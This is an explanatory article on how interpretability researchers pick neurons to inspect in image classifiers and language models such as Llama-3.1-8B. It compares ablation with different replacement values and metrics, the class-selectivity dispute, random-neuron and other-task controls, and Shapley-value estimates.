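# Choosing which neurons to inspect in a large network: ablation, transfer learning and conductance

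## Why neurons must be selected, and three meanings of an important neuron

An artificial neural network does a very large amount of simple arithmetic to turn an input, such as a photograph or a piece of text, into an output, such as a label or a guess at the next word. A training procedure adjusts millions or billions of numbers, called weights, until the outputs are good enough. Nobody writes out the steps, so the finished network comes with no description of what its parts do. Interpretability researchers try to work out such a description, and many start from the network's basic units, its neurons.

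A large network has too many neurons to examine one at a time, so an interpreter needs a rule for choosing which ones to inspect. In *How Important Is a Neuron?*, Dhamdhere, Sundararajan and Yan (2018) proposed one such rule, conductance, which computes how much of the change in the output passes through a neuron. They checked it against two others. Ablation removes a neuron and measures the damage, and transfer learning trains a small classifier on selected neurons to see how well they work for a task. Each rule rests on a different idea of what makes a neuron important.

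### Neurons, layers and gradients

A neuron is a unit inside the network that outputs one number, called its activation. To compute the activation, the network multiplies each number coming into the neuron by a weight, adds up the results, and passes the sum through a simple nonlinear function. A common one, the rectified linear unit or ReLU, keeps positive sums and replaces negative ones with zero. The activation changes with the network's input even though the weights stay the same.

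Neurons are arranged in layers, and the activations of one layer are the inputs to the next. Networks for images usually contain convolutional layers, in which a group of neurons, called a filter, applies the same weights at every position in the image. If one neuron in a filter responds to a patch of red in the top left corner, the others respond to red elsewhere, so researchers usually score the whole filter as one unit.

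Most current language models are transformers. A transformer splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and keeps a long list of numbers, which researchers call the residual stream, for each token. Attention layers move information between tokens. Multilayer perceptron (MLP) layers, also known as feed-forward layers, process each token's list separately and hold about two-thirds of the model's weights. A neuron is one coordinate of an MLP layer just after the nonlinear function, where Gurnee, Nanda and colleagues (2023), in *Finding Neurons in a Haystack*, measured activations.

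Each MLP neuron has input weights, which determine which lists of numbers activate it, and output weights, which form a vector. The layer multiplies this vector by the neuron's activation and adds the result to the token's list. *Transformer Key-Value Memories Are Nearly as Interpretable as Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) writes a layer's output as the sum of these contributions plus a constant, so what one neuron adds within a layer is well defined, at least arithmetically. Many recent models have gated MLP layers, where the activation is the product of two weighted sums, one of them passed through the nonlinear function. In these models, an activation can be strongly negative as well as strongly positive.

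The gradient of the output with respect to a neuron is the rate at which the output changes when the neuron's activation changes very slightly. Software can compute the gradients for every neuron in one backward pass through the network, so they take little computation. A gradient describes only the effect of small changes, and it can be zero even though switching the neuron off entirely would change the output.

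### How many neurons there are, and what it takes to read one

Llama-3.1-8B is an open-weight language model from Meta with about eight billion weights. It is small by current standards, but interpretability researchers still use it heavily. According to *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024), Meta's paper on the model family, it has 32 layers with 14,336 MLP neurons in each:

32 × 14,336 = 458,752 neurons.

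The largest model in the family has 126 layers of 53,248 neurons each, or about 6.7 million in total. Some researchers define "neuron" more broadly. *Neuron-Level Analysis of Cultural Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025) also counts units inside the attention layers, which adds 196,608 for the 8B model.

To inspect a single MLP neuron, a researcher usually starts with its inputs. They run a large body of text through the model, record the neuron's activation at every token, and look for what the excerpts with the highest activations have in common. They then multiply the neuron's output vector by the matrix that the model uses to score possible next tokens, which gives a number for each token in the vocabulary. The neuron promotes the tokens with the highest numbers and suppresses those with the lowest. This practice of reading both inputs and outputs goes back to *Transformer Feed-Forward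 Layers Are Key-Value Memories*, in which Geva, Schuster and colleagues (2020) found that MLP units respond to recognisable patterns in text and raise the probability of tokens likely to follow those patterns, particularly in the upper layers.

Reading only the excerpts that activate a neuron most strongly can miss part of its behaviour. In *Scaling Automatic Neuron Description*, Choi, Huang and colleagues (2024) show a neuron in the chat version of Llama-3.1-8B whose highest activations fall on excerpts mentioning the eastern Sierra and the east coast. Its most negative activations fall on excerpts about Portland, Puget Sound and other places in the Pacific Northwest. Choi and colleagues also found cases where the behaviour they wanted to understand depended on weaker activations, which the top excerpts do not cover.

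For the same project, a human expert spent six hours writing descriptions of 100 randomly chosen neurons, or about 3.6 minutes per neuron. At that pace, describing all 458,752 neurons would take roughly 27,500 hours, close to 14 years of full-time work, and the expert described only one sign of each neuron's activation. Inspecting every neuron would also mean reading a lot of text. A public dataset for the earlier Llama-3-8B, described in the LessWrong post *exploring llama 3 8b mlp neurons*, holds 32 excerpts of 64 tokens for every MLP neuron, or more than 14 million excerpts and around 940 million tokens in total.

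Language models can take over much of this labour. Choi and colleagues had an automated system describe every MLP neuron in the model for about $0.046 each, or some $21,000 in total. On the expert's 100 neurons, the automated descriptions predicted activations slightly better than the human ones did. Money is therefore no longer the main obstacle for a model of this size, but the descriptions vary widely in quality. *Understanding Large Language Models* (2026) describes an earlier attempt on GPT-2, in which machine-written explanations closely matched the behaviour of more than 1,000 neurons but failed to capture that of the vast majority. More fundamentally, a description of what activates a neuron does not show whether the output depends on it, and a researcher who wants to know why a model gave a particular answer still has to find the relevant entries among 458,752.

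A shortlist is a realistic aim because some behaviours depend on few neurons. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, tested Llama-3.1-8B on sentences where it must choose between a singular and a plural verb. About 200 MLP neurons were enough to reproduce the model's preference almost completely. But the sentences followed four fixed templates, and a behaviour with less regular inputs may well need more neurons.

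### Three meanings of "important"

When researchers call a neuron important, they often mean that removing it changes the output. Ablation measures this directly by replacing the neuron's activation with a value that carries no information about the input, running the network again, and comparing the outputs. The comparison shows the causal effect of removing that neuron while the rest of the network stays in place, so if several neurons make the same contribution, removing one of them changes little. In *Large-scale Neuron Community Discovery Reveals Neuron-Sparse Behaviors in Language Models*, Shilov, Fel and colleagues (2026) found six neurons in Llama-3.1-8B that promote words starting with a vowel after "an". Removing all six disrupts most predictions, but removing any one does almost no damage.

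Other researchers call a neuron important if it carries useful information. To test for this with transfer learning, they keep the network fixed, train a small classifier, called a probe, on its activations for a new task, and see which neurons the probe needs. A neuron can do very well on this test without affecting the network's own output. For example, a neuron in a language model that is active whenever the text is in French would be an excellent basis for a language detector, whether or not the model's next word depends on it.

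Importance can also mean a neuron's share of a change in the network's output. As the input changes gradually from an uninformative starting point, such as a black image, to the actual input, the output changes too. Conductance divides this change in output among the neurons of a layer, so that their shares add up to the total. A neuron that lowered the output gets a negative share.

These three meanings can give the same neurons different scores. Suppose two neurons always have identical activations, and an output needs either one but gains nothing from having both. Removing one doesn't change the output, so ablation gives each neuron a score of zero. A classifier restricted to a single neuron does equally well with either, and which one it uses depends on chance during training. Conductance gives each neuron half the credit. Each score is valid for a different purpose. Someone who wants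 to disable a behaviour should care about the effect of removal, and should remove the two neurons together. Someone building a detector can use either neuron. Someone explaining where a particular output came from would want to know about both.

### Important for one input, for a class, or for the whole network

A neuron's score also depends on which inputs are used to measure it. Conductance, like most attribution methods, starts from a single input, such as a photograph or a sentence. To learn which neurons matter for recognising bananas in general, a researcher has to combine scores over many pictures of bananas, as Dhamdhere and colleagues did for the classes in their image network. Ablation studies often use a broader set of inputs still, reporting the drop in accuracy over an entire test set.

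Moving between these levels loses information. A neuron that is decisive for one rare kind of input has little effect on an average over all inputs. If a neuron raises the correct answer's score on half of the inputs and lowers it on the other half, its effects can cancel out in the average. Taking absolute values before averaging prevents this but loses the direction of the effect.

*Neuron-Guided Interpretation of Code LLMs* (2025) shows why the scope matters in practice. The study sorted neurons in Llama-3.1-8B by how their activity varied across programming languages, then ablated groups of them and had the model write code in five languages. Removing 14,304 "language-agnostic" neurons reduced the score to zero in all five. Removing 1,260 neurons labelled as specific to Go had mixed effects, from a 14.3% drop in one language to an 18.2% gain in another. The first result is less informative,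 despite the larger effect, because the group was more than ten times larger and the scores would also be zero if the model had simply lost the ability to write coherent text. Neurons that every task depends on are no more important for code than for anything else the model writes. A shortlist meant to explain one task therefore needs a comparison with other tasks.

### Important neurons and readable neurons

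Neurons need to be scored for importance because the ones that are easiest to understand are not necessarily the ones that matter most. Morcos and Barrett (2018), in *Understanding deep learning through neuron deletion*, deleted neurons from image classifiers and measured the loss in performance. They then compared that loss with how selective each neuron was, meaning how far it responded to one category of image and ignored the rest. They found little relationship between the two, and neurons that were active only for cats were no more important than neurons that responded to a confusing mixture of images.

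Morcos and Barrett showed that class selectivity is a bad guide to a neuron's importance. Selectivity is only one kind of readability, since a neuron can be easy to understand without favouring any category. Dhamdhere and colleagues found a filter that highlights glare and another that highlights red regions, and both were influential for images with quite different labels. Such filters would score low on selectivity. Whether readability in a broader sense is also a bad guide to importance is a separate question, and the answer depends on how one tests an interpretation of a neuron.

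The gap between the two properties also appears in language models. Arora and colleagues traced how a chat version of Llama-3.1-8B gets from Dallas to Texas to Austin when asked for the capital of the state containing Dallas. They used an attribution score to select 257 neurons, then chose by hand 23 with particularly meaningful descriptions and based their account of the reasoning steps on those. This is sensible, since 257 neurons are too many to take in. But the second step selects for readability, and the other 234 neurons had also passed the threshold for importance.

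### Whether a neuron is the right thing to select

Many neurons are polysemantic, meaning that they respond to several unrelated patterns. This is a problem for any shortlist, because a neuron can be selected because of one pattern while the excerpts shown to a reader illustrate another. Choi and colleagues found "bible" neurons that were active on text unrelated to the Bible.

The usual explanation is superposition, in which a network with more features to represent than neurons spreads each feature over several neurons and uses each neuron for several features. Gurnee and colleagues found evidence of this in models of up to 6.9 billion weights, mostly in the early layers. In the middle layers they found neurons that seem dedicated to a single property, such as whether a text is Python code, but they cautioned that nobody can yet show conclusively that a neuron responds to only one thing.

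The best-known alternative is the sparse autoencoder, a separately trained network that re-describes a layer's activations using a much larger set of units, often called latents, only a few of which are active at a time. Researchers hope that each latent corresponds to one concept. However, sparse autoencoders require extra training, reproduce the original activations imperfectly, and can split what looks like one concept over several latents. *Disentangling MLP Neuron Weights in Vocabulary Space* (Avrahamy, Gur-Arieh and Geva, 2026) uses a method that needs no training data and breaks an individual neuron's weights into several directions, each tied to its own small set of tokens.

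There are still reasons to begin with neurons. An MLP layer applies its nonlinear function to each coordinate separately, so a single coordinate is more likely to be meaningful by itself there than elsewhere in the network. In the verb-agreement tests of Arora and colleagues, small sets of neurons also accounted for the model's behaviour about as well as equally small sets of autoencoder latents, once the researchers used a good attribution score. Switching to latents would not remove the need to choose. *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models* (Paulo, Mallen and colleagues, 2025) points out that sparse autoencoders can have millions of latents, which are also too many to read by hand.

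## Ablation: measuring a neuron by removing it

Ablation scores a neuron by how much worse the network performs without it. Li and Janson (2024), in *Optimal ablation for interpretability*, define the score for any part of a network as a difference in loss, where loss is a measure of error:

ablation score = loss without the neuron − loss with the neuron

A large positive score means that the network depended on the neuron for the inputs tested, while a negative score means that it did better without the neuron. The next layer still needs some number in the neuron's place, and both that number and the choice of metric affect the score.

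### Ways to measure the damage

Accuracy, the share of inputs the network gets right, is the easiest metric to understand. It changes only when removing the neuron turns a right answer into a wrong one or the reverse, so it misses smaller effects. Loss is usually the negative logarithm of the probability the network assigns to the right answer, so it changes whenever that probability does.

Researchers who study language models often use the logit difference. A logit is the raw score a model gives a possible next token before converting the scores into probabilities. The logit difference is the correct token's logit minus the logit of a chosen wrong token. KL divergence compares all the output probabilities before and after the removal, and it doesn't require specifying a correct token.

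Suppose a model chooses between "is" and "are" and gives the correct word a probability of 0.9. A researcher removes a neuron, and the probability falls to 0.6. Accuracy stays the same because the correct word is still the more probable one. The loss rises from 0.105 to 0.511, which gives the neuron a score of about 0.41. The logit difference falls by 1.79, from 2.20 to 0.41, and the KL divergence is 0.23.

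Suppose removing a different neuron raises the probability to 0.99. The loss score is about −0.10, but the KL divergence is still positive, at 0.14, because it measures how far the outputs moved, whether or not they improved. A shortlist based on KL divergence can therefore include neurons that made the model's answers worse.

### The procedure and its cost

To score every neuron by ablation, a researcher takes these steps:

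1. Run the intact network on a set of test inputs and record the metric.
2. Pick one neuron and run the same inputs again. Each time the network computes that neuron's activation, overwrite it with the replacement value before the next layer uses it.
3. Compute the metric again. The difference from step 1 is the neuron's score.
4. Restore the neuron, repeat with the next one, and rank all of them at the end.

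To ablate a convolutional filter, the researcher overwrites its activations at every position in the image. In a language model, they can overwrite a neuron's activation at every token or at only one, such as the last token before the answer. Overwriting it at one token tests only what the neuron does at that token.

Ablation takes one extra forward pass (one run of the network from input to output) per neuron per input. This is manageable for large components such as attention heads. *Interpreting Transformers Through Attention Head Intervention* (2026) describes an early study that removed each of the 144 heads in the language model BERT in turn. Scoring all 458,752 MLP neurons in Llama-3.1-8B on 1,000 prompts would take about 459 million forward passes. At 1,000 prompts per second, that would take more than five days for one task and one replacement value. A researcher can save roughly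 half the computation by storing the activations of the layers before the neuron, which the removal doesn't affect, and rerunning only the later layers.

Ablating a group of neurons together takes much less computation than ablating them one at a time, because it needs only one extra pass per input, whatever the size of the group. Much recent work on language models therefore uses a faster estimate to choose a shortlist of neurons and ablation to check it.

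### What to put in the neuron's place

The simplest replacement value is zero. The neuron then adds nothing to the next layer, so the score shows how the network performs without it. But as *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) points out, there is no reason to expect zero to be neutral for a network's components.

If a neuron's activation stays between 4.9 and 5.1 on every input, it carries almost no information about the input, and the network would work just as well with the constant 5 in its place. But the later weights adjusted to a value near 5 during training, so setting the neuron to zero gives the later layers a combination of inputs that never occurred in training, and the output may get much worse. The neuron then gets a high score, even though a researcher who inspected it would find that it responds almost equally to every input.

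Mean ablation avoids this by setting the neuron to its average activation over a dataset. *Thinking Sparks!* (2025), a study of attention heads, explains the difference by splitting a component's output into its average and its variation around that average. Zero ablation removes both, whereas mean ablation removes only the variation, so it tests whether the network uses the changes in the neuron's activation from one input to the next. The nearly constant neuron would get a score close to zero.

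The result of mean ablation depends on the dataset used to compute the average. If every prompt in the dataset calls for a verb, a neuron that signals "a verb comes next" has a high average activation, and mean ablation leaves that signal in place. This is useful for studying how the model chooses between two verbs, but someone studying how it predicts that a verb comes next would miss the neuron.

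An average can also be a value that the neuron never takes. A neuron that outputs 0 on 90% of inputs and 10 on the rest has a mean of 1. Replacing its activation with 1 gives it a small false activation on most inputs, while replacing it with 0 would leave most of its outputs unchanged. Pochinkov (2024) proposed peak ablation, which uses the neuron's most common activation instead. That value would be roughly 5 for the nearly constant neuron and 0 for this one.

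Another option is to copy the neuron's activation from a different input. The replacement is then a value the neuron really produces, although it may not fit with the activations around it. If the input is drawn at random, the score measures how well the network does with a realistic activation unrelated to the current input. Each draw gives a different result, so the researcher has to average over several.

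The researcher can also deliberately choose another input that differs in one respect and has a different correct answer. For "The keys on the table", this could be "The key on the table". This counterfactual ablation tests whether the neuron carries the information that distinguishes the two inputs, in this case whether the subject is plural. The new activation contains information that favours the wrong answer, so this is not strictly a removal. Papers use the name "resample ablation" for both versions, so readers have to check which one a study used.

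Li and Janson instead asked how well the network could have performed without the neuron. Their method, optimal ablation, replaces the neuron's activation with the constant that gives the lowest average loss. If L(a) is the average loss when the activation is fixed at a, this constant is the value a* that minimizes L(a). Zero and the mean are also constants, so neither can give a lower loss than a*. Drawing the replacement at random gives an average of L(a) over the possible draws, which can't be lower than the minimum, L(a*). Optimal ablation therefore gives the lowest score of any method whose replacement value is independent of the input.

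The proof also helps interpret the other scores. Neither the constant a* nor a random draw contains any information about the input, so if the random draw does more damage, the extra damage can't come from lost information. *Optimal ablation for interpretability* attributes it to "spoofing", where the replacement value misleads the later layers. The proof doesn't cover counterfactual ablation, because that method's replacement value depends on the input.

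Finding the constant takes extra computation. *MIB* (2025), a benchmark for interpretability methods, started from the mean and adjusted the value by gradient descent for up to 1,000 steps of 20 examples each. This is reasonable for a few hundred attention heads, but doing the same for every neuron in Llama-3.1-8B would take as many as nine billion training examples.

### How much the replacement value changes the results

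In some networks, the choice between zero and the mean makes almost no difference. *Different types of syntactic agreement recruit the same units* (2025) compared the two on tests of grammar. In five of seven language models, including Llama and Mistral, the performance drops from the two methods correlated at 0.988 or higher. The average activations in these models were very close to zero, so the two replacement values were nearly the same. In GPT-2, where averages are often well away from zero, the correlation was only 0.541.

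Mean ablation can do more damage than zero ablation, although researchers often describe it as the gentler method. In the neuron-deletion experiments described earlier, from *On the Importance of Single Directions for Generalization*, Morcos, Barrett and colleagues (2018) removed filters from image classifiers and found that replacing them with their mean did significantly more damage than setting them to zero. Their networks used ReLUs, so many of the filters may have been usually silent, like the neuron above. In *Understanding Helpfulness and Harmless Tension in Reward Models* (2026), a study of models that score the answers of other models, mean ablation gave more variable results than zero ablation, so the researchers used zero ablation for the rest of their experiments.

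For a shortlist, the ranking matters more than the size of the scores. *Beyond Importance* (2026) divided GPT-2 small into 24 groups of components and scored each on recalling facts. The first MLP layer ranked highest whether the replacement was zero, the mean or activations from other prompts. Rankings of smaller components can be less stable. *Conditional Co-Ablation* (2026) ranked attention heads in the same model by single ablations and checked how well the ranking identified a known set of backup heads, which take over when other heads fail. The ranking scored 0.603 with zero, 0.691 with randomly drawn activations and 0.753 with the mean (0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect). Backup heads are unusually hard to find with single ablations, but the difference between 0.603 and 0.753 is due entirely to the replacement value.

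In *Modular Cognitive Architecture Emerges in Large Language Models*, Han, Andreas and colleagues (2026) made a similar comparison for groups of MLP neurons. They collected 46 tasks in four domains: language, formal reasoning (arithmetic, logic and code), physical reasoning and social reasoning. For each task, they used a gradient-based estimate to select the top 0.1% of a model's neurons. They then ablated those neurons while the model worked on a different task, either in the same domain or in another.

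The main experiments covered six models and used counterfactual values. Han and colleagues repeated the ablations with the mean and with zero on Qwen2.5-32B, an open-weight model with about 1.77 million MLP neurons. Each group contained roughly 1,770 neurons. The table gives the average drop in accuracy in percentage points, first on other tasks from the same domain and then on tasks from the other three domains.

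| Domain of the ablated neurons | Counterfactual | Mean | Zero |
|---|---|---|---|
| Language | 19.6 / 0.4 | 6.2 / 0.6 | 8.5 / 0.7 |
| Formal reasoning | 32.9 / 2.7 | 8.0 / 0.6 | 6.2 / 0.7 |
| Physical reasoning | 14.9 / 3.6 | 1.8 / 0.6 | 3.7 / 0.6 |
| Social reasoning | 5.6 / 1.5 | 1.9 / 0.6 | 1.5 / 0.6 |

The neurons mattered more for their own domain than for the others with every replacement value, so the study's main conclusion doesn't depend on which value is used. But the size of the effect does, and counterfactual values caused between two and eight times as much same-domain damage as the other two methods. Han and colleagues expected this, since counterfactual values push the model towards the wrong answer. Someone who saw only the mean-ablation result for physical reasoning, a loss of 1.8 points, might conclude that those neurons hardly matter. The order of the domains by damage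 also changes, with formal reasoning damaged most by counterfactual and mean values and language damaged most by zero.

Han and colleagues ablated the same groups of neurons with all three values, and they selected those groups using an estimate based on counterfactual activations. Their results show that a finished shortlist can pass the test with each value, but not that ranking neurons separately with each value would produce the same shortlist.

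The best replacement value therefore depends on the purpose. Counterfactual values suit a question about one contrast, such as singular versus plural, because they preserve everything the two inputs share. For a broader ranking, the mean or a randomly drawn activation is usually safer than zero, at least in networks whose average activations are far from zero. If a neuron ranks high with only one replacement value, it is worth checking whether the neuron ever takes that value.

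### The dispute over class selectivity

The choice of metric was at the centre of a dispute about whether the neurons that respond to a single class are important. Morcos and colleagues measured class selectivity with an index borrowed from neuroscience. For each neuron or filter, they computed the average activation for every class, found the class with the highest average, and compared it with the average over all the others:

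selectivity = (highest class − other classes) / (highest class + other classes)

A filter with an average activation of 3 on cats and 1 on everything else has a selectivity of (3 − 1) / (3 + 1) = 0.5. Selectivity is 0 for a filter that responds equally to all classes and 1 for a filter that responds to only one.

Morcos and colleagues tested a small network on handwritten digits (MNIST), an 11-layer convolutional network on small photographs in ten classes (CIFAR-10), and a 50-layer network on the larger ImageNet collection. They set each neuron or filter to zero in turn and measured the change in loss on the test images. If selective neurons were more important, removing them would increase the loss more.

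In the digit network, the rank correlation between a neuron's selectivity and the damage from removing it was only 0.095, and removing many highly selective neurons had almost no effect. In the CIFAR-10 networks the correlation was −0.428, so removing more selective filters tended to do less damage. On ImageNet, removing selective filters did no more damage than removing unselective ones.

The negative correlation came mostly from the early layers, and later layers showed no relationship. Depth may explain part of the overall correlation, because selectivity increased in later layers while ablations did more damage in early ones. Morcos and colleagues found similar results when they replaced selectivity with mutual information, which also captures small amounts of information about many classes. They concluded that studying a network through its most selective neurons may be misleading, but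 left open whether this also holds for neurons selective for a feature rather than a class.

Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2018), in *Revisiting the Importance of Individual Units in CNNs via Ablation*, ran similar experiments but measured the loss of accuracy on each class separately. They used two convolutional networks, AlexNet and ResNet18, trained on either ImageNet, which has 1,000 kinds of object, or Places, which has 365 kinds of scene. One filter in the AlexNet trained on Places responded to beds. Removing it lowered overall accuracy only from 50.6% to 50.4%, but accuracy on youth hostels fell by 23% and on bedrooms by 15%.

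With 365 classes of equal weight, a fall of 23 points in one class lowers overall accuracy by 0.06 points. A few classes also improved slightly after each removal, which offset some of the losses. In the last convolutional layer, removing any one filter lowered overall accuracy by less than 1%, yet for more than half of the filters, removal caused a drop of over 10% in at least one class.

Zhou and colleagues confirmed that a filter's selectivity is a poor guide to the overall damage from removing it. But when they ranked filters by the damage to the worst-hit class, selective filters came out as more important. Information about a filter's selectivity also correctly predicted which class its removal would hurt most in about 38% of cases, far above chance with 365 classes.

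Large damage to the worst-hit class could be due to chance, because almost any disturbance to a network changes some answers, and with 365 classes, one is bound to do badly. To control for this, Zhou and colleagues also removed random directions, each a mixture of all the filters in the layer. The worst-hit class lost less accuracy than when they removed a real filter, which is good evidence that the concentrated damage comes from the filters themselves.

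Leavitt and Morcos (2020), in *Selectivity Considered Harmful*, argued that ablation couldn't settle the matter. Removing a neuron shows what happens to a network whose training assumed that the neuron would be there. It can't show whether the network needed to learn selective neurons in the first place. So they controlled selectivity during training, by adding a term to the quantity that training minimises:

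training loss = classification loss − α × average selectivity

A negative α penalizes selective filters, and a positive α rewards them. Leavitt and Morcos trained 20 copies of each network at every setting. For ResNet18 on Tiny ImageNet, a reduced version of ImageNet, an α of −1 cut average selectivity from 0.35 to 0.22 and raised accuracy from 51.57% to 53.60%. An α of −3 cut selectivity to 0.12, and accuracy was indistinguishable from that of the ordinary network. On CIFAR-10, another network lost only about 2% in accuracy when its selectivity fell by a factor of 20.

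Encouraging selectivity reduced accuracy even at the smallest positive α tested, and by an α of 5 the Tiny ImageNet network's accuracy had dropped to around 25%.

A network might avoid the penalty by moving its selectivity from individual filters to combinations of filters. To check, Leavitt and Morcos searched each network for the weighted combination of filters with the highest selectivity. That maximum also fell as the penalty grew, so the networks had become less selective rather than just moving their selectivity into combinations.

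This study is strong evidence that image classifiers don't need highly selective filters, but it doesn't overturn what Zhou and colleagues found. A network trained with a penalty can learn to recognise bedrooms in some other way. The ordinary network has already learned to use its bed filter, and removing that filter lowers its accuracy on bedrooms. An interpreter usually wants to explain an existing network, so the class-by-class ablations are more relevant for choosing which neurons to inspect.

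The choice of metric determines which neurons make the shortlist. Suppose removing one filter lowers accuracy by 0.3 points in each of 365 classes, and removing another lowers it by 15 points in bedrooms and nowhere else. Ranked by overall accuracy, the first filter scores 0.3 and the second 0.04. Ranked by the worst-hit class, the first still scores 0.3 but the second scores 15. Both rankings are valid, but a researcher who wants to know how the network recognises bedrooms would miss the second filter if they ranked by overall accuracy. In a language model, average loss over general text has the same weakness, so the logit difference on prompts about the behaviour in question is usually a better metric.

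### Neurons that every task needs

Even with a narrow metric, the shortlist can include unwanted neurons. As with the "language-agnostic" neurons in the code study, neurons may score highly only because the model can't write coherent text without them. Such neurons would be near the top of the shortlists for arithmetic, translation and naming capital cities.

*Sparse Neuron Ablation Triggers Catastrophic Collapse of the Language Core* (Lu, Tang and Cavallaro, 2026) reports an extreme case in models that describe images in words. In one model, removing a handful of neurons from the part that produces language made the model give empty or meaningless answers. A second model failed only after the researchers had removed a thousand or more.

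Lu and colleagues used photographs of ten kinds of object, including dogs, cars and cups. In the fragile model, the same few neurons caused the collapse for every kind. The collapse also occurred when the input was text with no image. If the researchers had tested only photographs of dogs, they could easily have mistaken these neurons for ones that recognise dogs.

Researchers use two kinds of control to avoid such mistakes. A random-neuron control removes the same number of randomly chosen neurons and measures the damage, to show how much of the effect comes from removing that many neurons. Zhou and colleagues used this control when they removed filters one at a time, each time choosing the filter that most reduced accuracy on a given scene. After they removed ten filters, accuracy on that scene had fallen by more than 40% on average, while removing random filters made a negligible difference.

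The contrast is not always so clear. In the grammar study, setting the selected 1% of units to their mean lowered performance by 7.88% on average, while doing the same to random units lowered it by 5.82%. About three-quarters of the drop would therefore have occurred without any selection. For a fair comparison, the random neurons should also come from the same layers as the selected ones, because Morcos and colleagues found that ablating neurons in early layers does more damage regardless of which neurons are chosen.

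A random-neuron control can't identify neurons that every task needs. The neurons in Lu and colleagues' fragile model would pass it easily, because removing random neurons had almost no effect on the model. Identifying such neurons requires an other-task control, in which the researcher removes the same neurons and tests the network on tasks that shouldn't depend on them. The second number in each cell of the Qwen2.5-32B table comes from such a control. When Han and colleagues replaced the language neurons with counterfactual values, accuracy fell by 19.6 points on other language tasks and by only 0.4 points elsewhere, so the model as a whole doesn't depend on those neurons.

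Han and colleagues also examined the damaged model's writing by asking it how a rubber band left in a hot car would differ from one kept at room temperature. This time they set the top 5% of neurons for a domain to zero. The model got the physics right but made grammatical mistakes when its language neurons were removed, and it wrote grammatical sentences that reached the wrong conclusions when its physical-reasoning neurons were removed. In this one example, neither removal made the model worse at everything.

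Other-task controls can also help decide how long a shortlist should be. In Qwen2.5-32B, ablating the top 0.05% of neurons for a task lowered accuracy by 15.0 points on other tasks in the same domain and by 1.2 points in other domains, a ratio of about 13 to 1. Ablating the top 5% lowered accuracy by 43.0 and 16.6 points, a ratio of less than 3 to 1. The longer list has a larger effect, but a much larger share of that effect is general damage.

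A researcher can build the control into the ranking by subtracting the average drop on comparison tasks from the drop on the task of interest. Dividing the drop on the task of interest by the comparison drop is less reliable when the comparison drop is small. The language neurons above have a ratio of 49 to 1, but it would have been half that if the damage elsewhere had been 0.8 points instead of 0.4. The result also depends on the choice of comparison tasks. Comparing addition with subtraction would filter out most neurons that deal with numbers, which suits a study of what is special about addition but not a study of arithmetic. Comparing addition with writing poetry would keep the number neurons, but it might also keep neurons needed for any question with a short, exact answer.

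## Removing neurons one at a time when they overlap or cancel

Each ablation score concerns a single neuron, but researchers usually want the 100 neurons with the highest scores to account for a behaviour together. To get from one to the other, they have to assume that the effects of removal are roughly additive:

damage from removing a set ≈ sum of the damage from removing each member alone

If this held exactly, removing the 100 highest-scoring neurons together would do more damage than removing any other 100. In *Towards falsifiable interpretability research*, Leavitt and Morcos (2020) criticised a closely related assumption in work on single neurons, that each one is responsible for a clearly defined part of the network's behaviour.

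An MLP layer in a transformer adds up its neurons' contributions, so the effects of removing neurons also add up in that layer's output. But later layers apply nonlinear functions to the total, so removing two neurons can change the network's output by much more or much less than the sum of their separate effects.

### Redundant neurons

Suppose a network has three neurons, each of which outputs 1 if it fires and 0 if it doesn't. The network outputs 1 if at least two neurons fire, and 0 otherwise.

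Suppose an output is 1 when at least two of three neurons fire, and 0 otherwise. On an input where all three fire, removing any one leaves the output at 1, so every neuron gets an ablation score of zero. If we added these scores, we would predict that removing two neurons also has no effect, but the output then falls to 0.

Scores from removing one neuron at a time understate the neurons' combined effect when the network can lose any one of them without changing its output, but they overstate it when several neurons are each necessary. For example, on an input where only two of the neurons fire, removing either one changes the output from 1 to 0, so each scores 1. The scores add up to 2, but removing both neurons lowers the output by only 1.

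Real networks contain both situations. Leavitt and Morcos suggested that redundancy may be one reason studies of selective neurons reached conflicting conclusions, since a property critical to a network can appear in many neurons, none of which matters much by itself. The six "an" neurons in Llama-3.1-8B are an example.

One remedy is to remove neurons in pairs as well, but the 458,752 MLP neurons in Llama-3.1-8B form about 105 billion pairs. Testing pairs could also miss three neurons that can each do the same job, because removing any two leaves the third. Greedy removal, which takes out the neuron whose removal does the most damage and then scores the rest again, needs far fewer runs. However, if all the relevant neurons score zero, the first step can't identify any of them.

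### Averaging over orders of removal

The Shapley value, which comes from game theory, deals with redundancy by measuring a neuron's effect in many versions of the network, each missing a different set of other neurons. To compute it, a researcher removes all the neurons one at a time in some order and records how much performance drops with each removal. A neuron's Shapley value is its average drop over all possible orders.

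Three neurons can be removed in six orders. When all three fire in the two-of-three network, the first removal never changes the output, the second always lowers it from 1 to 0, and the third changes nothing. Each neuron comes second in two of the six orders, so its Shapley value is 1/3. The three values add up to 1, which is the full drop in output when all three neurons are removed.

*Neuron Shapley* (Ghorbani and Zou, 2020) applied the Shapley value to image classifiers. Ghorbani and Zou chose it because it is the only way to divide a network's performance among its neurons that meets three conditions. A neuron that never affects performance gets zero, two interchangeable neurons get equal scores, and a neuron's scores for two performance measures add up to its score for their sum.

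Computing the exact values is impossible for a large network, because the number of subsets doubles with every additional neuron. Ghorbani and Zou estimated them for the 17,216 filters of Inception-v3, a network trained on ImageNet, using three shortcuts:

1. They sampled random orders of removal and averaged over those.
2. They stopped following an order once performance fell below a threshold, and counted the remaining filters' effects in that order as zero. Removing about 10% of the filters at random was enough to break the network, so this saved more than 90% of the work.
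3. They kept a confidence interval for each filter's score and stopped sampling filters that were clearly inside or clearly outside the top 100.

In a smaller network with 2,976 filters, the third shortcut cut the number of samples to about 9% of what plain random sampling needed and produced nearly the same ranking. The computation for Inception-v3 still took 21 hours on 100 machines and, by Ghorbani and Zou's count, about 45 million forward passes. Llama-3.1-8B has 27 times as many MLP neurons as Inception-v3 has filters, and each of its forward passes takes far more computation.

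Removing the ten filters with the highest Shapley values lowered Inception-v3's accuracy from 74% to 38%, and removing the top 20 lowered it to 8%. Removing 20 random filters made no difference. Ghorbani and Zou also looked for filters that matter for a particular class, such as zebras or dumbbells. In the four classes they showed, removing the filters with the highest Shapley values damaged recognition of the class more than removing those with the highest single-ablation scores.

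This comparison somewhat favours the Shapley value, because Ghorbani and Zou judged each ranking by removing filters in groups, and the Shapley value already averages over group removals. But group removal is also the right test of whether a ranking can be used to choose a set of neurons, and single ablation did worse on that test.

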